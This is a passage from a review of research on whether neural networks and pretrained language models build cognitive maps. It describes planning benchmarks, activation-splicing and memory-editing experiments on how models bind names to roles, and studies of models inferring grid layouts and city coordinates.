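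According to later work cited by Dorrell and Whittington, the band-like units in such networks track movement along two directions separately. The network then combines them into hexagonal patterns because the target output favours such patterns. The hexagonal units, which are the most map-like, are therefore a product of the position code and do not perform the path integration. In the brain, by contrast, recorded connections suggest that grid cells help update the position.

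The torus kept its shape in all three environments, which suggests that the network reused one position code. But when Schøyen and colleagues trained the network on 10 or 50 environments, its spatial patterns became less distinct and its position errors stayed high for longer, even with proportionally more training. When they trained it on three environments one after another, it forgot the earlier ones.

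## What the tests show in pretrained language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from the same kind of sequences used to test them. A pretrained language model has learned mainly from general text, so it has to build a map of a new world from the prompt, with its weights fixed. The keys and values a transformer computes for the tokens in the prompt serve as its memory of that world, like the memory matrix in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine.

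A pretrained model may also answer from memorised text instead of a map. If a prompt describes the London Underground, for example, the model may be able to name the next station without using the prompt. Researchers therefore invent names or assign ordinary words to places at random. The model can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that a mother's mother is a grandmother, which is the kind of reusable structure a map needs. But it can also use rules for short, common patterns, so changing the names doesn't rule out every alternative to a map.

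### Early tests with described worlds

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight language models on written versions of planning experiments that people had done with images or videos. A typical prompt describes six rooms, two of which contain money, and asks which door to take. Follow-up prompts move the money, block a path or add a shortcut. The connections between rooms follow one of six graphs, and some prompts use people or objects instead of rooms.

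GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score on shortcuts through a new door from 0.56 to 1, but didn't help with shortcuts through a portal. The shape of the graph mattered as well as its size, since the models did worse on a tree with 7 places than on two parallel lines with 12.

On graphs made of dense clusters, the models could list the links correctly, but when they had to plan, they invented links, went in loops or took needlessly long routes. At the least random setting, GPT-4 failed in all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models might not understand the underlying structure. But a model that can list every link has the information it needs to plan a route, so these failures may come from poor search,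 as they may have in Dedieu and colleagues' plain transformer. The successes are also ambiguous, because the prompts for simple graphs included whole routes that a model could copy.

*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar gap between having a map and using it. GPT-4 was more accurate when the prompt revealed the surroundings one step at a time than when the prompt listed the whole map first.

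### Unstated relations and invented names

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) combined behavioural tests with interventions on the models' internal activity. It covered 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Each prompt gives two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model must then answer a question about a relation that may be unstated, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The prompt includes no worked examples, and the model answers in one word without writing out its reasoning. The 14 settings include family trees, comparisons of age and height, compass directions, networks of genes that activate or repress one another, and statements that two variables are equal. Qin and colleagues ran 50 trials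 of each experiment, with new names each time.

Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, and still did when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Memorised facts about particular people or places therefore can't explain the results. But the larger models had trouble recognising when a question had no answer. If Alice is taller than Beth, and Beth is shorter than Carol, either Alice or Carol could be taller, but the models didn't reliably answer "Unknown".

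The models could have produced these behavioural results by learning a separate rule for every combination of two relations, since there are only a few combinations and general text contains many examples of each. Qin and colleagues spliced together internal states from different prompts to find out how the models store the relations.

### Splicing the internal states of two prompts

The experiments follow the same basic procedure:

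1. Run the model on a control prompt and record its activity at every layer for each token in the statements.
2. Do the same for a donor prompt.
3. Replace part of the control activity with activity from the donor.
4. Ask a question while holding the spliced activity fixed.

The part of the model that processes the question can get information about the statements only through this activity, so its answers show what the activity contains.

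#### Storing names separately from roles

Suppose the control prompt is about Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and the donor prompt is about Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same roles. Qin and colleagues replaced the model's activity at the first "Beth" with its activity at the first "Eve". If the model stores a relation as a label on a person, the label "has mother Daisy" should be copied along with Eve. If it stores a family structure and binds names to the roles in it, Eve should take Beth's role and become Alice's daughter.

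The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice and that her daughter was Carol, although the prompt had linked Carol to the second "Beth", which the researchers hadn't changed. A transition cache that linked names directly would have no entry connecting Eve to Carol. The models must therefore have stored the middle person as a single role in the family and bound both "Beth" and "Eve" to it. When Qin and colleagues asked who Alice's daughter was, the model they examined most closely, Gemma 3 27B, split its probability between "Beth" and "Eve".

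The models might instead have stored only the order of the words and worked out the family relations when asked. Qin and colleagues tested this by swapping the position signals attached to Alice and Beth. If the model relied on word order, it should have reversed the first relation, but its answers hardly changed.

#### Combining a name with a role by addition

Qin and colleagues next asked whether the activity for a person is the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role:

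a(name, role) ≈ φ(name) + φ(role).

If the activity is the sum of a code for the name and a code for the role, changing the role should change the activity by the same amount for every name. In a made-up example with two units, the name codes are (2, 0) for Alice, (0, 3) for Carol and (5, 5) for Daisy, and the role codes are (1, 1) for grandmother and (4, 2) for granddaughter. Daisy's activity is (6, 6) as a grandmother and (9, 7) as a granddaughter, a difference of (3, 1). Adding this difference to Alice's activity as a grandmother, (3, 1), gives her activity as a granddaughter, (6, 2). Subtracting it from Carol's activity as a granddaughter, (4, 5), gives her activity as a grandmother, (1, 4).

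Qin and colleagues measured the difference using one name in two donor prompts, then added it to the activity for Alice and subtracted it from the activity for Carol. The model answered as if the two had exchanged roles. The method worked in most settings and models, but not in some ordering tasks. They suspect that later tokens in those tasks hold copies of the original roles, which the edit left unchanged.

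This test provides stronger evidence than the probe-based measures of separation in smaller networks, because the model itself uses the edited codes to answer.

### Links or coordinates

A model could store each relation as a link between two roles and join the links when a question requires it. It could instead work out each person's location as it reads, like an agent doing path integration. In a family tree, the location might be a generation. If Alice is at 0, her daughter Beth is at −1 and Beth's daughter Carol is at −2.

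To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relation. In the control prompt, Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. In the donor prompt, Beth is Alice's mother instead, so Carol is Alice's sister and belongs to generation 0. They copied the activity for the second relation, including the name "Carol", from the donor into the control. Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter if the copied activity holds only the link between Beth and Carol, but should become Alice's sister if it holds a location.

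The answers generally followed the links. The pattern was similar across settings, including one in which each person is exactly one year older or younger than the next. That setting is a good test because the exact age gaps make each person's position on a line easy to calculate, whereas "taller than" gives no distance.

The family trees also produced exceptions. When Qin and colleagues exchanged the control and donor prompts, Gemma 3 27B answered some two-step questions as predicted from the donor's locations and others as predicted from the control's links, although the spliced activity was the same. It also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, which was the same in both prompts. Locations would explain this, because Beth's would be generation +1, from the control, and Carol's would be −2, from the donor, which doesn't fit a mother and daughter. The activity may therefore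 contain both links and some location information, and Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which the model uses.

The prompts were also very short. Joining two links takes little work, so calculating locations in advance would save little. Testing longer chains would show whether models switch to coordinates when joining links becomes harder.

### A false memory that works in one direction

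To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that stores names separately from roles has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name bound to it. Qin and colleagues proposed that the first and last steps use different entries in the transformer's memory, with a name in the key and a role in the value for the first step, and the reverse for the last.

One test removed information about names from selected keys and values by replacing each with its average over many prompts with different names. The model still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not when they remained only in the earlier layers' values and the later layers' keys. About 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough for Gemma 3 27B to answer name questions about family trees.

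The researchers then replaced the values for Alice with the values for Daisy in the entries that convert roles to names. Gemma now answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still named Beth as Alice's daughter, and no consistent family tree could produce both answers. The edit changed Gemma's answers to questions whose answer had been Alice, but not to questions that started from her name.

A wrong answer to an inverse question therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the inverse relation, because it may have followed the right link and retrieved the wrong name. Yes-or-no questions can help separate these two failures, since a model can answer them by comparing roles without retrieving a name. Qin and colleagues edited the keys that lead from Alice's name to her role, then tested the model with questions of this kind. The false memory worked in both directions, with the model agreeing that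 Beth's mother was Daisy and that Daisy's daughter was Beth.

The entries they found were sufficient but not necessary. At some stages of the search, the model could also answer using only the entries the researchers had set aside, and in some other settings the edits didn't have the predicted effect. Backup copies may explain both results. (These experiments concern relations stated in a prompt, whereas Detkov and Thomson's models had to learn relations through training.)

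### Inferring a layout from a walk

Qin and colleagues' prompts named every relation. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which models had to infer a layout from a list of words. The researchers randomly assigned unrelated common words to the squares of a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid and generated a random walk. They also used lines of 16 or 25 places, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. The prompts contained no actions, so the models had to infer directions from which words occurred next to each other.

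Four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters generally developed internal activity that resembled the layout. As the walk got longer, words from nearby squares acquired more similar codes than words from distant ones. This alone is weak evidence for a map, because attention could produce a similar pattern without one. Attention mixes each word's code with those of recent words, which on a random walk mostly come from nearby squares.

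The models could usually continue the walk with a valid next word when the walk formed the start of their own response. Their accuracy fell sharply when the same walk appeared in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The internal codes matched the layout at least as well in the second case, so Lepori and colleagues call the representation "inert", meaning that the model has it but does not use it.

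However, a model can continue the walk without a map. Every place has its own word, so the model only has to remember which words have appeared next to the current one. The models may therefore not have used the layout in either condition. Lepori and colleagues didn't edit the codes, so their experiments don't rule this out.

#### Applying a rule on the map

Their second task makes more use of the layout. After the walk, the prompt gives examples that pair a word with the word two squares below it, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new word. The walk never goes directly between the new word and its match, so a list of neighbours doesn't supply the answer. Other versions use one step down, or two steps down and one across.

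The open-weight models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for both the one-step and two-step rules. Guessing a neighbour at random would score 33% on the one-step rule.

A different shortcut could produce a similar score on the two-step rule. Only eight squares on a 4-by-4 grid have another square two steps below them, and the prompt gives six of these pairs as examples. The examples and the question together use 13 of the 16 words, and the answer is always one of the remaining three. A model that picked an unused word at random would score 33% without knowing the layout, which is only a little below the actual result of about 40%.

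The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. So most of the difficulty came from obtaining or using the layout, not from learning the rule.

### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each received a walk of 1,500 words or a list of 1,500 neighbouring pairs. Some did fairly well with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. All four models date from 2025, so newer models may score differently.

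The failures don't seem to come from difficulty with rules or neighbours. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt gave the coordinates, and all the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at predicting a valid next word, especially on grids. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models often identified a grid of the right size, though this answer counted as correct even if the model had put words in the wrong squares.

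One might expect this pattern from models that store links instead of coordinates. On a line, a model can find the word two steps away by following links without turning back, once the examples have shown which way to go. On a grid, it also has to work out which of up to four unlabelled links points in the same direction as the links in the examples, which requires combining many small squares into one consistent layout. Lepori and colleagues couldn't examine the internal activity of the Gemini and GPT-5 models, so this explanation remains untested.

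Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its scores substantially, especially for predicting the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's written reasoning contained mistakes and that its internal codes were sometimes more reliable.

Explicit spatial reasoning was more consistently useful in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), a benchmark that converts visual scenes into detailed text, where it improved models' results significantly. The models were good at answering questions about local details but weaker at keeping a whole scene consistent.

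### Learning coordinates through further training

A language model can learn the coordinates of places if it is trained on many descriptions of them. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city 100 kilometres wide with 1,024 named places. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. Every place name was a new token, so the model could not rely on memorised text about it.

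After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11% and bearings with an error of 0.79%. Even with 40% of the pairs, the errors were only 2.63% for distances and 5.36% for bearings.

The researchers then trained a probe with two hidden layers to read each place's coordinates from the model's activity. On places the probe hadn't been trained on, its average error was 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres for the same model before training on the city. The distances between the places' codes also closely followed the distances on the map, a comparison that doesn't depend on a probe.

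Storing this city as coordinates takes 2,048 numbers, two for each of 1,024 places, whereas storing the distance and bearing separately for 80% of all pairs would take about 838,000. Qin and colleagues' prompts contain only two relations, so coordinates save almost nothing there. This difference may help explain why the two studies found different kinds of storage, though the difference between learning in the weights and reading from a prompt could matter just as much.

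#### Using the coordinates to navigate

Xia and colleagues next trained the model on shortest routes through the city, where roads run every kilometre in both directions and allow different speeds. They held back 200 places. In one version, training included routes between these places and the others, but none between two held-back places. The model then gave the exact shortest route for 84% of the new pairs.

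In a harder version, the held-back places didn't appear in any training route. The model had to combine the locations it had learned in the first stage with what it had learned about roads. It never produced the exact shortest route, but it went in roughly the right direction and ended about 10 kilometres from the goal. A model trained without the first stage ended about 50 kilometres away. The coordinates learned from sentences therefore probably helped with navigation, but they weren't precise enough for the model to find the best roads.

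Xia and colleagues also changed one step in routes the model had originally predicted correctly, then let it continue.

| Change | Next road is correct | Later roads are correct | Distance from goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 km |
| Different road | 12% | 63% | 27 km |
| Different distance | 59% | 78% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 44% | 75% | 56 km |

The taxi models trained on shortest paths were similarly fragile. In Xia and colleagues' model, a probe tracked position along a route with an average error of 3 kilometres, which is small on a map 100 kilometres wide but three times the distance between neighbouring roads. If the model's own estimate was equally rough, it was good enough for heading towards the goal but often not for identifying the current road. The model recovered better at places where training routes often turned, so it may have relied partly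 on familiar turns.

### Whether a graph searched on demand is a map

Under the definition of a map as positions connected by actions, a system can have a map without keeping track of locations as it goes, though some researchers might reserve the term "cognitive map" for systems that do. George and colleagues' clone-structured model also stores a graph and searches it when planning a route.

With a graph of links, a model can predict the result of a step the agent has never taken, provided it has learned how actions combine. At step 8 of the worked route, for example, the agent could trace a known path from the upper bell to the frog by going up to the leaf, left to the empty square and down. Up and down cancel, so the path is equivalent to one step left. A model that can simplify the path this way can predict "frog" without having stored coordinates.

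A model with coordinates can compare two distant places directly, but a model that joins links has to do more work for each extra link. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much of this work it can do before it answers. A transformer that joins links should therefore become less accurate as the number of links between two places increases, even when the prompt stays the same length. GPT-4's lower scores on more distant goals fit this prediction, although the longer problems may also have been harder for other reasons.

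Writing out the search gives a model more steps in which to find a route. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 50,000 route-planning problems on grids of up to 10 by 10 squares, then tested them on grids of up to 20 by 20. Some models learned to write only the route, and others also wrote a conventional chain of reasoning that traced the route backwards. Neither kind generalised well to larger grids.

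A third group of models learned to write out the possible moves from each square, the squares those moves led to, and finally the path from start to goal. These models solved more than 40% of problems at a complexity of 25 on the study's scale, although they had trained only on problems up to 15. Prompting alone didn't produce this behaviour.

Kim and colleagues call the written search a cognitive map, but their prompts already gave the coordinates of the start, goal and obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to search a map they are given, but it does not show that they can build one. Building and searching are harder to separate when a model must also infer the layout. Qin and colleagues point out that written reasoning creates new keys and values, so a model may revise its map while using it.

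A stored graph should also connect places or roles, not just their names. Qin and colleagues' splicing experiment supports this, because Eve inherited Beth's daughter without any stored link between their names. But every person in the prompts had a different name, so the experiment didn't test aliasing. A prompt with two people called Beth, each with a different mother and daughter, would be a harder test. If asked for the granddaughter of one Beth's mother, a model that links names might give the other Beth's daughter, while a model with a separate role for each Beth should give the correct daughter.
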